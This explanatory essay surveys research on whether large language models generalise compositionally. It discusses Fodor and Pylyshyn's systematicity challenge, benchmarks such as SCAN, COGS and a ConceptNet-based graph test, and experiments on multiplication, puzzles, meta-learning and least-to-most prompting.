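# Whether large language models generalise compositionally, and how graph-based commonsense tests bear on the question

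## What compositional generalisation means and how a graph can test it

Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. A person who learns an invented verb, "to dax", can immediately follow the instruction "dax twice" because she already knows what "twice" does to other verbs. Lake and Baroni (2017) use this example in *Generalization without Systematicity*, which tests whether neural networks can do the same. In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks, as devices for learning associations, could not account for this ability in people, and the question is still debated.

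Today the question is mostly about large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and coding agents. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that no training set can hold every mathematics problem or program that users will want, so a model has to meet new problems by recombining old skills. Researchers disagree about whether models can do this. In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) write that models able to solve superhuman tasks remain unreliable at solving unseen problems by combining familiar ones, but they also present a set-up in which models do this rather well.

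### What a language model learns from

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses the tokens so far to compute which one is likely to come next. The computation depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts these numbers so that the predictions better fit a vast body of text. Developers then adjust them further in post-training, for example with instructions and good answers to them. Pretraining uses far more text than the later stages. For Olmo 3 7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports 5.93 trillion tokens for pretraining, 150 billion for an intermediate stage and 45 billion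 for post-training.

A trained model can also pick up a task from its prompt, the text that a user gives it. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, called this in-context learning and made it famous with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. They put solved examples, called demonstrations, in the prompt, typically between 10 and 100, followed by one unsolved case. For instance, a prompt might contain some English phrases with their French translations, then an English phrase alone. The model wrote the missing translation without any change to its weights.

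Brown and colleagues left open whether a model doing in-context learning learns the new task from the demonstrations or recognises a pattern it absorbed in pretraining. A later textbook, *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), leans towards the second view and treats demonstrations as an efficient way to activate what the model learned in pretraining. The difference matters for testing composition, because a model that gets a supposedly new combination right after a few demonstrations may have built it from the parts or may have seen it in its pretraining data.

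### Known parts, unseen combination

A test of compositional generalisation must therefore use parts the model knows in combinations it has not met. Failure on an unfamiliar part shows only that the model did not know the part, and success on a familiar combination may be recall. Fodor and Pylyshyn imagined the extreme case of recall, a speaker who stores whole sentences with their meanings, as in a dictionary, and cannot understand any sentence the dictionary lacks.

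A primitive is one of the parts being combined, and a composition is a particular combination of primitives. In "brown cat", the primitives are "brown" and "cat", and the composition is the pair.

In *Compositionality decomposed*, Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) tried to sort out what researchers mean by compositionality. They began with the linguist Barbara Partee's formulation of the principle, that the meaning of a whole depends on the meanings of its parts and on how syntax combines them. They noted that this principle alone excludes nothing, since even a speaker with the sentence dictionary satisfies it by treating every sentence as a single part. So they replaced the question of whether a system is compositional with five behavioural tests, two of which have become standard.

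Systematicity is the ability to recombine known parts in new ways, at any length. Someone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" also understands "brown cat". To test for it, Hupkes and colleagues choose two words, let the model meet each of them only in contexts without the other, and then present the two together, provided that the pair is plausible given the rest of the data. Productivity is the ability to handle combinations longer or deeper than any seen before. Here the researcher sorts the data by length, trains on the short items and tests on the long ones. The two abilities come apart easily: "brown cat" is no longer than "brown dog", so a model could manage it and still break down on a sentence of forty words. (The other three tests concern synonyms, whether a phrase keeps its meaning inside a larger one, and whether a model applies a rule even to its exceptions.)

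Hupkes and colleagues also argued for running such tests in small artificial languages, where the experimenter knows every rule and every training item. With natural text, a model may score badly only because little in its training data required it to learn the rule, and it may score well from memory or by using a shortcut.

SCAN, the data set in Lake and Baroni's study, is a language of this kind. Its 13 words form 20,910 commands, and the network must translate each command into a sequence drawn from six actions, so "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. The best-known test item is "jump twice". The training data include "jump" many times but only on its own, while "walk", "run" and "look" appear both alone and in every sort of combination, including with "twice". A learner that has extracted the rule "to do something twice, do it and then do it again" can apply it directly to get the correct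 answer, JUMP JUMP.

COGS (Kim and Linzen, 2020) applies the same design to something closer to English. The network must translate a sentence into a formal representation of its meaning, and the test sentences put familiar words in grammatical positions where the network has not seen them. Some items test the dative shift, the alternation between "she mailed a letter to Tom" and "she mailed Tom a letter". A verb might appear in training only in the first pattern, while other verbs appear in both, and the test then uses that verb in the second.

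In the first tests, neural networks generalised poorly. When Lake and Baroni split the SCAN commands at random, so that test items resembled training items, their best recurrent network (an older design that processes a sequence one element at a time) got 99.8% right. When they trained on commands needing up to 22 actions and tested on commands needing 24 to 48, the best score was 20.8%. On new combinations with "jump" it was 1.2%. According to *CompoST* (2025), Kim and Linzen likewise found that models trained on COGS often failed to generalise across alternations such as the dative shift. These results are dated and come from small networks trained only on the artificial language. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) reports that by 2023 a specialised method had reached perfect performance on compositional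 benchmarks.

Lake and Baroni repeated the SCAN "jump" experiment with "turn left" as the command that the network met only alone, and the best network scored 90.3%. Their explanation is that the action of turning left also occurs in many other training items, such as the answer to "walk left", so the network had seen it combined with other actions. The jumping action occurred nowhere else. They then added a few combined "jump" commands to the training data. Eight of them raised the score on the remaining combinations to 38.3%, and 32 raised it to 88.4%. So the networks could generalise, but they needed more examples than a rule-follower should, and their success depended heavily on which examples they saw.

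This design is hard to apply to large language models. Lake and Baroni controlled all the data their networks had processed, but nobody can list the combinations that occur in six trillion tokens of web text. Brown and colleagues already had to check whether GPT-3's training data contained test questions. Researchers who test large models by in-context learning therefore usually control the prompt instead. An item counts as in-distribution if the demonstrations are of the same kind, and as out-of-distribution if they are not. "Unseen" in such a test means unseen in the demonstrations, which is a weaker condition than the one SCAN imposed.

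### Facts as a graph

The parts in SCAN are words, and the parts in COGS are words and grammatical positions. A test can also use facts as the parts. A knowledge graph stores facts as labelled links between concepts. Each link is a triple of a starting concept, a relation and an end concept. For example, (dog, HasA, tail) means that a dog has a tail. The direction matters because (tail, HasA, dog) would mean that a tail has a dog.

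ConceptNet is a large, free knowledge graph of everyday facts. Version 5.5, described in *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016), has over 21 million links between more than 8 million concepts and uses a core set of 36 relations. Most of the links come from Wiktionary, the online dictionary, but Speer and colleagues say much of the graph's character comes from an MIT project that collected common knowledge from volunteers, and from online games designed for the same purpose. These sources supplied facts that dictionaries seldom state, such as that a wheel is part of a car or that people use cars for driving. One weakness is that a concept is normally a word rather than a sense of a word, so "lead" the metal and "lead" the verb share an entry.

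Such a graph is useful for testing composition because it has a small set of relation types. Each type can serve as a primitive, and the researcher can see exactly which ones an item needs. *Compositional Generalization with Grounded Language Models* (2024) uses a graph's typed links this way to test for systematicity. Fu and Frank (2024), in *The Mystery of Compositional Generalization in Graph-based Generative Commonsense Reasoning*, do the same with ConceptNet in their benchmark CGGC, the most direct test of this kind.

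In their example, a model receives three concepts, pizza, cheese and oven, with the links (pizza, HasA, cheese) and (pizza, AtLocation, oven), and must use all three in one plausible sentence, such as "He puts a cheese pizza in an oven." The primitives are HasA and AtLocation, and the composition is their use together. One demonstration in the prompt combines HasA with a different relation, UsedFor. A dog has a tail and a tail is used for wagging, which gives "The dog is wagging his tail." Another combines AtLocation with UsedFor in a sentence about a man who paddles his canoe on a lake. The demonstrations therefore include both HasA and AtLocation, but never together, so the item tests systematicity. It does not test productivity, because the test sentence need not be longer than the demonstrations.

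The command "jump twice" has only one right answer, JUMP JUMP, but many sentences about pizza are acceptable, and a language model's training data includes text about pizza.

### Sequence, tree and graph

Graphs also matter because of the shape of the combination. In a sequence, each step uses the result of the one before it. He and colleagues give the example of building a sorted structure by inserting 1, then 2, then 3. Length makes a sequence difficult because an early mistake corrupts every later step.

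In a tree, separate lines of reasoning can join. From "Alex is a dog" and "all dogs are mammals" it follows that Alex is a mammal. Combining this with the fact that Alex is not mean gives "Alex is a mammal and not mean". Each intermediate result still supports only one later conclusion.

A graph does not have that restriction, so one result may feed several later steps, and one step may draw on several earlier results. He and colleagues point out that a model writing out its reasoning as text can write a chain in only one order, but a graph with branches in several. Where branches meet, the model also has to retrieve results from further back in its own text instead of continuing from the last line.

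When the links in a graph are facts rather than reasoning steps, the smallest combination is two links joining three concepts. Fu and Frank sort their items by the three ways the links can be arranged. The links may run one after the other in the same direction, as from dog to tail to wagging. They may share a source, as the two links from pizza do. Or they may share a target, as when an oven and a fridge are both in a kitchen. A graph can contain both shared sources and shared targets, but a tree whose links all point away from its root cannot contain a shared target, and one whose links all point towards its root cannot contain a shared source.

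A graph can also hold more than one path between the same two concepts. Suppose we add to the pizza graph that cheese is in the fridge and that the fridge and the oven are both in the kitchen. Cheese and oven are now connected both through pizza and through fridge and kitchen, but only the path through pizza leads naturally to a sentence about baking. A model that follows links one after another has no basis for choosing that path. To choose it, a model has to consider the concepts together.

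Findings from one kind of graph may not carry over to the other. In He and colleagues' graphs, each point is a calculation, and the links show which calculations must be done before others. In ConceptNet, each point is a thing or an activity, and the links don't set an order. Two links from the same point give two facts about one thing, such as a pizza, which a speaker can often put into a single phrase.

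### Three views of the evidence

One view is that language models succeed by matching a problem to fragments familiar from training, and fail as problems move away from those fragments. Another is that they do compose under the right conditions, for instance when the software around a model splits an unfamiliar task into familiar-looking pieces, as Zhang and colleagues propose. The third is that the tests are flawed. In *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, Qi, Ye and Bian (2026) argue that items like those in SCAN and COGS already state in the question which parts to combine, so scores on them measure how well a model carries out a given combination, not whether it can find one.

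## The view that language models match familiar fragments

The case for this view combines a 1988 philosophical argument about what a neural network can explain with experiments since 2023 on what language models get wrong. They support each other less directly than people often assume, because the argument concerns the reasons for an ability and the experiments measure only whether a model has it.

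### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

Fodor and Pylyshyn observed in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also being able to understand "the girl loves John". Their imagined speaker who only stores whole sentences might well have such gaps, because she can learn any sentence without the others. Vocabulary does have such gaps (one can know "cat" and not "deciduous conifer"), but grammar does not.

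They held that thought works the same way. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, and they expected the same of animals. An animal that can learn to pick the picture where the square is larger than the triangle should also be able to learn to pick the one where the triangle is larger. To explain this, they proposed that thoughts, like sentences, have parts. If the thought that John loves the girl is a structure made of symbols for John, loving and the girl, then a mind that can form it already has everything it needs to form the other thought.

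Connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with neural networks, offered no such explanation. In the networks Fodor and Pylyshyn discussed, one unit might stand for a whole thought, such as "P and Q and R", and another for "P and Q". The researcher's labels make the two units look related, but nothing in the network relates them. One can wire a network to infer P from both thoughts, or just as easily to infer P from the first but not the second. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that real minds never infer P from the first but not the second, and that a theory that allows both patterns equally doesn't explain why.

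Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate the point with a language of only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. If every speaker knows all four and never just three, an analysis into two terms and a relation explains why. A plain list of the sentences does not, even though it would be enough for a speaker to use the language. So a network could pass every behavioural test and still leave Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 question open. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) treats the argument as a dilemma. Networks either lack structured symbols, in which case they should fail where people succeed, or have them, in which case they merely implement the symbolic system that Fodor and Pylyshyn argued for. Only the first half, which is the half that matters for language models, makes a testable prediction.

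Connectionists replied that networks can hold structured representations. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, pointed out that several network builders had already tried to provide them, so structure could not be the real point of disagreement. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky developed a method that assigns a list of numbers to each role (lover, loved) and each filler (John, the girl). It binds a filler to its role by multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other, then adds the bound pairs together. Swapping the fillers turns "John loves the girl" into "the girl loves John". Goodale and Mascarenhas note that Smolensky accepted that a network needs considerable ingenuity to get what a symbolic system gets automatically. Other designs followed, and *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) found it generally unclear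 whether they met the challenge.

Nobody builds Smolensky's bindings into today's language models. Whatever structure they have, they picked up in training.

### A multiplication as a graph

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, gave the view its best-known experimental form. They proposed that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, solve multi-step problems by "linearized subgraph matching". Dziri and colleagues represent a calculation as a computation graph, in which each point is a value and arrows lead to it from the values used to compute it. Each value comes from one basic operation. In a long multiplication such as 7 × 49, the operations are multiplying two digits, adding, taking the last digit, carrying, and joining digits together.

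| Layer | Value | How it arises |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7, 4, 9 | digits in the question |
| 1 | 63 | 7 × 9 |
| 1 | 28 | 7 × 4 |
| 2 | 3 | last digit of 63 |
| 2 | 6 | carry from 63 |
| 3 | 34 | 28 + 6 |
| 4 | 4 | last digit of 34 |
| 4 | 3 | carry from 34 |
| 5 | 343 | 3, 4 and 3 joined |

A value's layer is the length of the longest path to it from the question, and the problem's depth is its highest layer, here 5. The number of values divided by the depth measures how much must be computed in parallel. For this graph, that is 11 divided by 5, or 2.2. Larger multiplications are both deeper and wider.

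A language model writes in one order, so training it on this procedure requires the graph to be "linearized", or flattened into a line in which every value comes after the values it depends on: 63, 3, 6, 28, 34, 4, 3, 343. Dziri and colleagues use "subgraph" to mean a value together with all the values that lead to it. If the training data include 49 × 27, the working contains the whole graph for 49 × 7, so a model later given 49 × 37 could reproduce that piece from memory. They suspected that models rely on such pieces and do not learn the rule that would work for any digits.

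### What exhaustive training achieved

They tested three tasks. The first was multiplying numbers with up to five digits. The second was Einstein's puzzle, in which the model had to work out who lives in which house and what each person owns from clues such as "Eric is the person who owns a Toyota Camry". In the third, the model had to choose numbers from a list to make the largest possible sum without choosing two that were next to each other in the list. Between January and May 2023 they ran models including GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 500 test problems per task.

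With no special training, ChatGPT got 55% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right and GPT-4 got 59%. On all three tasks, accuracy fell from nearly perfect on the smallest problems to nearly zero on the largest. Solved examples in the prompt helped very little, and not at all on the puzzle.

To test whether the models had seen too little arithmetic, Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 (continued its training on a narrow task) with about 1.8 million multiplication problems, 142,000 number lists and 41,000 puzzles. For multiplication, they used every problem up to a certain size, except for a tenth held back for validation and a tenth for testing. The puzzles had up to four houses with four attributes each, and the lists had up to five numbers. GPT-3 became almost perfect on held-back problems of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones.

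Dziri and colleagues then trained GPT-3 on the full working, written out step by step in a format called a scratchpad. After training on multiplications of up to three digits by two, the model was again nearly perfect inside the training range and failed completely outside it. Neural networks sometimes switch from memorising to generalising long after they have fitted their training data, an effect known as grokking. They spent $50,000 on prolonged question-and-answer training and $40,000 on prolonged scratchpad training without seeing this effect. They also considered whether the way GPT-3 splits numbers into tokens caused the failures. A smaller model, GPT2-XL, trained from scratch on 90 million examples with one token per digit, still failed on three-digit by three-digit test problems.

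This is a failure of productivity, since the held-out problems were longer or wider than the training ones. It is much weaker evidence about systematicity, because GPT-3 did solve unseen problems of the sizes it was trained on, though that doesn't show how it solved them.

The most telling evidence for this view comes from answers that are partly or accidentally right. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model can get it right while ignoring all the other digits. Dziri and colleagues measured such dependencies by relative information gain, (H(Y) − H(Y|X)) / H(Y), where H(Y) is the uncertainty about a piece of the answer and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains once some part X of the question is known. The last digits of the two numbers score 1 for the last digit of the product, and their first digits score about 0.79 for its first digit.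 The models learned these correspondences, and often got the first and last digits right in a wrong answer. When the scratchpad-trained GPT-3 got a four-digit by two-digit multiplication right, its working contained at least one error in 82.3% of cases, which suggests that it had remembered those answers rather than worked them out.

The direct evidence for subgraph matching is weaker. For multiplication and the number lists, Dziri and colleagues counted how often the pieces of a model's working occurred in its training data, and found them much more often when the final answer was right. Some of this correlation may come from the method, because they took the pieces from the model's own working, and a piece that contains a mistake will rarely appear in training data made of correct working.

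They also found that most wrong values came from applying a correct operation to an earlier wrong value, and fewer came from a new mistake at that step. They took this as a sign that models can perform single steps but cannot plan and compose several of them. A model that composed properly but made occasional mistakes would show the same pattern, because one early mistake makes the later values that depend on it wrong too.

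### Why long tasks fail even when each step is reliable

If a model gets each step right 98% of the time and the steps are independent, its probability of completing 20 steps without a mistake is 0.98 to the power 20, or about 0.67. The probability falls to about 0.36 for 50 steps and 0.13 for 100.

Dziri and colleagues prove a version of this for steps that build on one another. Let s be the chance that the model is right after n − 1 steps, ε the chance of an error at each step, and c an upper bound on the chance of returning to the correct value after an earlier mistake. The chance of being right after step n is at most (1 − ε)s + c(1 − s). As the number of steps grows, this upper limit approaches c / (c + ε). With ε at 0.02 and c at 0.001, that is about 5%, however well the model knows each operation.

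The calculation does not show that a model fails to compose. Dziri and colleagues say that it holds for anyone or anything that performs the steps well but imperfectly, so a person who gets one step in fifty wrong would also solve only about two thirds of 20-step problems. Showing a failure of composition would take further evidence, such as a score below what the error rates of the single steps predict.

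The result also depends heavily on c. Dziri and colleagues assume it is tiny, which is reasonable for a model that writes each line once and moves on. But developers train reasoning models to write long chains of intermediate steps before answering, and these models can go back and check their work. If such a model caught and repaired half its mistakes, c would be about 0.5 and the upper limit would rise from 5% to 96%.

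*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) tests the effect of length by making easy tasks more tedious but no harder. Models still failed, which the paper attributes partly to accumulated errors. But the models also took shortcuts, such as guessing or eliminating options too quickly, and they did worse when the vocabulary of a logic task changed. Occasional slips would not explain the vocabulary result, which fits the fragment-matching view well.

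Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, took questions that a model had answered correctly in all three attempts and put several of them, unchanged, into one prompt. Accuracy fell by much more than expected from the separate error rates. Even Claude Opus 5, a frontier model, lost about seven percentage points when given ten questions at once from GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

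The excess failure is real in current models, but Li and colleagues attribute it to reduced effort. The models wrote less reasoning per question as the number of questions in a prompt, k, increased, roughly in proportion to k^−0.54. At ten questions, they wrote about 29% of the usual amount for each. They then failed questions that needed long reasoning but still correctly answered those that needed little. The questions were independent, so the models had no answers to combine. A score below the predicted one can therefore arise without any failure of composition, and a sceptic has to rule out reduced effort first.

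### The sceptical case since 2025

The scores in *Faith and Fate* come from models of early 2023, and there seems to be no published rerun of the same three tasks on the models of 2026. Current models' results on other multi-step problems suggest that the old scores would not hold. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Qwen3.8 27B, an open model of moderate size, solved about 98% of a set of competition mathematics problems when given them one at a time, and Claude Opus 5 answered about 90% of the GPQA-Diamond questions. Dziri and colleagues' view that writing one word after another poses a fundamental difficulty, which step-by-step working cannot remove, now looks too strong. Their narrower finding, that training on small problems does not necessarily teach a model to solve large ones, does not depend on how good GPT-4 was.

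Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) extended the argument to reasoning models in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on puzzles whose size they could control. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks between pegs and n disks take at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero as the puzzles grew. In the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to fall at about eight disks, or 255 moves. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help.

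The collapse alone proves little. A model that gets 99% of moves right would complete a 255-move solution only about 8% of the time. Giving such a model the algorithm would not help, because it already has the method and makes its errors in carrying it out.

Shojaee and colleagues make a better argument by comparing puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost perfectly, and could make about 100 correct moves on the ten-disk version. In River Crossing, where pairs of people must cross in a small boat under certain restrictions, it failed with three pairs, typically going wrong at about the fourth move. That puzzle takes only 11 moves, so length cannot explain the failure. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had probably seldom met larger River Crossing puzzles in training, because the web has few worked examples, but they did not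 test this.

Critics found that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a solution exists only if the boat holds at least four people or the number of pairs is at most one less than twice the boat's capacity. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-person boat for the larger groups, so the puzzles with six or more pairs had no solution, and the models' scores of zero on them don't measure their reasoning ability. The three-pair puzzle is solvable, though, and the contrast with the Tower of Hanoi still holds.

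*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) attributes the models' failures to the limit on how much they may write. At its corrected estimate of ten tokens per move, eight disks would need about 325,000 tokens if a model had to repeat the whole list of moves at every step, far over the limit of 64,000. Writing the list once would take about 2,550. The objection therefore holds only if the list must be repeated, and Shojaee and colleagues report that the models mostly stopped well short of the limit.

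Goodale and Mascarenhas returned to Fodor and Pylyshyn's original challenge, which Lake and Baroni, the creators of SCAN, claimed to have answered in a 2023 *Nature* paper. Lake and Baroni trained a small transformer on many miniature languages, in which some invented words named coloured discs and others named operations such as "repeat three times". For each item, the network saw a few examples from one language and had to give the meaning of a new string. The network matched human performance, and Lake and Baroni called their best version perfectly systematic.

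Goodale and Mascarenhas tested that version on different strings. Of 100 randomly generated strings in the same grammar, the network got 51 right under every assignment of words to colours and 25 wrong under every assignment. It could interpret a string of the form "x surround y after z thrice" when all three places held the same new word, but often failed when the first place held a different word. The training rules had produced between two and eight discs, and the network could not learn a rule that produced nine discs or only one. New networks trained without any rules of length four could not reliably learn "four times" either, although they had seen rules of lengths three and five. A learner with a concept of repetition would surely have learned it.

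This is probably the clearest recent demonstration of what the fragment-matching view predicts, but the network was small and trained only on these languages. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better on the new strings, but they did not test any people. The one figure for large models is old, GPT-4's 58% on Lake and Baroni's task. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) draws a similar conclusion about neural networks in general, and Khalid, Nourollah and Schockaert (2025), in *Large Language and Reasoning Models are Shallow Disjunctive Reasoners*, find that models rely on shortcuts in spatial and temporal problems.

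### Whether people do it too

These arguments all compare models with a thinker who applies rules regardless of content. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, doubt that people think this way. People who can state the rule for even numbers sometimes judge 798 to be odd. In Studdiford and Lupyan's own experiment, 142 people and 46 language models completed short everyday scenarios. Both groups got it right that soup on the stove gets warmer when Ali turns the stove on, but when the soup was on the table, both often missed that it would get colder.

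People scored 71% on average. The model that resembled them most, Gemma 4 12B, scored 61%, and the difficulty of each kind of question for the model correlated with its difficulty for people at 0.89. Studdiford and Lupyan then looked inside the models for units that respond to a scenario's particular content and units that respond to its abstract structure. When they disturbed each type of unit, they found that the content-sensitive units were mainly responsible for the models' resemblance to people.

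On this reply, the sceptics describe the models correctly but are wrong that people differ from them. It applies less well to the strongest models in the study, DeepSeek-R1 (90%) and GPT-5.2 (87%), which scored higher than the human participants and resembled them less. It also doesn't answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's own examples, because an English speaker who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John", however misleading the content. Their defenders can add that people sometimes make mistakes in using an ability they have, although a second group of participants tended to repeat their mistakes when given the same questions again. The reply still has force for everyday facts, where a model's errors suggest that it lacks a human ability only if people do better on the same items.

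## The view that language models compose when conditions are right

Supporters of this view accept that neural networks often fail to recombine what they know, but they attribute these failures to the training and the form of the question. They argue that an ordinary network can learn to compose if its training rewards composing and covers enough combinations, and that a trained model composes better when it can work in steps. Griffiths (2025) makes the strongest claim in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, co-written with Lake, arguing that neural networks match people in compositionality and productivity when researchers hold both to the same standards. Griffiths also concedes that the networks in these demonstrations learned from data generated by symbolic systems.

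### Teaching a network to compose

The main evidence comes from Lake and Baroni's *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), which compared people and a small network on the same task because earlier claims about human ability had rested mostly on thought experiments. Goodale and Mascarenhas later criticised this network.

They taught 25 people seven invented words. Four stood for coloured circles, and three were functions, which changed or rearranged the circles next to them. The meanings varied from person to person, but one version included these words:

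| Word | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| dax, wif, lug | red, green, blue | "dax" is red |
| fep | repeat the circle before it three times | "dax fep" is red, red, red |
| blicket | put the circle before it on both sides of the circle after it | "wif blicket dax" is green, red, green |
| kiki | swap what comes before it with what comes after it | "dax kiki lug" is blue, red |

The participants could look at 14 solved examples while they worked out ten new strings. The fourth colour word, "zup", appeared in the examples only on its own, like "jump" in SCAN. Some strings combined the functions. In "wif blicket dax kiki lug", for instance, "wif blicket dax" gives green, red, green, and "kiki" then swaps this with "lug" (blue) to give blue, green, red, green.

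People gave exactly the right answer 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% of the time when the answer was longer than any in the examples. Their mistakes followed patterns. Some people treated every word as the name of one circle, and others ignored the swap and kept the circles in the order of the words.

Lake and Baroni then trained a transformer with only about 1.4 million parameters by a method they call meta-learning for compositionality. A program invents a miniature language by choosing random meanings for four colour words and three function words, then uses it to generate solved examples and further strings. The network receives the examples with one unsolved string and must produce the circles, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right answer more likely. The program then invents another language in which the same words have new meanings, so "dax" may change from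 a colour to an instruction. Because memorised meanings do not carry over, the network can improve only by working out the meanings from the examples and applying them to the new string.

Lake and Baroni trained the network on 100,000 of these languages and mixed typical human mistakes into the training answers, about as often as people had made them. They then froze the weights and tested the network on the language from the human experiment, which they had kept out of the training set.

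The network from the best training run got every string right when it gave its most likely answer. When its answers were instead sampled from its output probabilities, it was right 82.4% of the time overall and 77.8% of the time on longer answers, slightly better than people on both measures. It also tended to do worse on the same strings as people did (a correlation of 0.79 over the ten strings). The resemblance between its errors and people's is less impressive, because the network was trained on human-like errors and still overused one of them. That error, treating each word as one circle, accounted for 56.3% of its mistakes and 24.4% of people's.

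The method also worked on the older benchmarks. The same kind of transformer got 99.27% of the SCAN "jump" items wrong with ordinary training and 0.22% wrong with meta-learning. On the COGS items that put familiar words in new positions, the error rate fell from 6.08% to 0.87%. But the network got every item wrong when SCAN required longer answers than it had practised, and also on three types of COGS item with new sentence structures. On these benchmarks, it therefore showed systematicity but not productivity. Its success with longer answers in the invented languages is a weaker form of productivity, because those answers were longer than the examples in the prompt but no longer than those in its training.

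### Whether the training gives the answer away

Critics object that Lake and Baroni trained the network for exactly the kind of recombination they tested. Goodale and Mascarenhas point out that training and test use the same task and the same class of languages, and they regard the method as a kind of pretraining. The network's vocabulary is fixed and its weights do not change during the test, so it cannot take in a word from outside that vocabulary.

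*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* measures the overlap between the training languages and the 200 that Lake and Baroni set aside to check the network during training. No rule set among the 200 exactly matched one from training. But if one ignores which word names which operation or colour, 179 of them use a combination of operations that also occurs in the training set. The network might therefore have memorised the patterns of operations and learned only to match words to them. Even so, on the three hardest of these languages it answered only 41%, 52% and 54% of the strings correctly, and in the worst case it confused a word meaning "twice" with one meaning "thrice".

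Proponents reply that the method is meant to provide practice. Irie and Lake (2024), in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, argue that ordinary training neither rewards a network for handling new combinations nor gives it the chance to practise, so failures after such training are weak evidence about what networks can learn. People may need practice too. Lake and Baroni note that children get better at learning words as they grow up, and that schools spend years teaching mathematics and logic.

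Both sides largely agree on where the method stops working. Lake and Baroni write that the network succeeds when a new language resembles the ones it practised on, even if the test string is unlike the examples in the prompt, but that it does not automatically handle kinds of generalisation it has not practised. They conclude that the result meets Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, while the critics conclude that the network depends on its training set in a way that a human learner does not. The critics have the stronger case about this network, since its failure to learn "four times" from examples of "three times" and "five times" is hard to excuse as a lack of practice. But the experiment does refute the claim that a standard network cannot learn to use a new word systematically from a single example.

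Irie and Lake think that ordinary text gives language models some of the practice. A text may introduce a new concept and then use it in another context a few sentences later, and a model has to handle this to predict the next word. They add that rare combinations may need special training, and that language models learn from trillions of words where a child needs millions. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* argues that networks do not naturally learn to compose by adjusting their weights to a single task, but can compose when they learn from examples in the prompt. Such in-context learning reproduced the human pattern both in a network with special training and in large language models. It is less clear why the ability appears in the language models, since nobody explicitly trained them for it.

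### Working in steps

Prompting experiments with GPT-3 provided early evidence for this view in large language models. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) used the version of SCAN in which the test commands require longer answers than the training commands. Instead of training the model, they gave it only a few solved examples.

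Least-to-most prompting has two stages. First, eight examples show the model how to break a command into shorter ones. Then 14 examples show it how to translate commands into actions, and it translates the shorter commands one at a time, with its previous answers added to the prompt. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) illustrates this with "look around right thrice and walk twice". The model splits the command into "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice". It translates "look right" first and uses the answer to translate "look around right", which means turning right and looking, four times over. The full command requires 26 actions, but each step adds only a little to what the model has already translated.

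Zhou and colleagues compared this method with standard prompting, whose examples give only commands and answers, and with chain-of-thought prompting, whose examples also show intermediate steps. The chain-of-thought prompt contained the same 14 translation examples but no splitting stage. The table shows the percentage of SCAN commands that each version of GPT-3 translated correctly.

| Prompt | code-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 |
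|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.4 | 6.0 | 16.7 |
| Chain of thought | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.2 |
| Least-to-most | 60.7 | 76.0 | 99.7 |

*From Frege to chatGPT* presents this result as evidence that compositionality can emerge in a model trained to predict the next word. It also attributes part of the improvement to chain-of-thought prompting, but in these tests chain of thought did no better than the standard prompt. The improvement came from least-to-most prompting, which splits the command into parts and reuses the answers. This method also did best on a simpler task, joining the last letters of a list of words. With 12 words, code-davinci-002 scored 0% with the standard prompt, 31.8% with chain of thought and 74.0% with least-to-most.

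GPT-3 probably did not recall the SCAN answers, because it would then have done well with the standard prompt too. The stronger objection is that Zhou and colleagues did much of the composing themselves. They worked out how to split the commands and chose the 14 examples to cover the meaning of every kind of command in SCAN, which has a grammar of only 20 rules. They also let the model write repetitions in shorthand, as in "LOOK" * 2, and expanded them with a script, although they showed separately that the model could expand them with 99.7% accuracy. The experiment shows that GPT-3 could combine known parts once it had a plan, but not that it could find a plan for an unfamiliar problem. Reasoning models now write out steps without such a prompt, and recursive harnesses like the one Zhang and colleagues propose split the problem in software.

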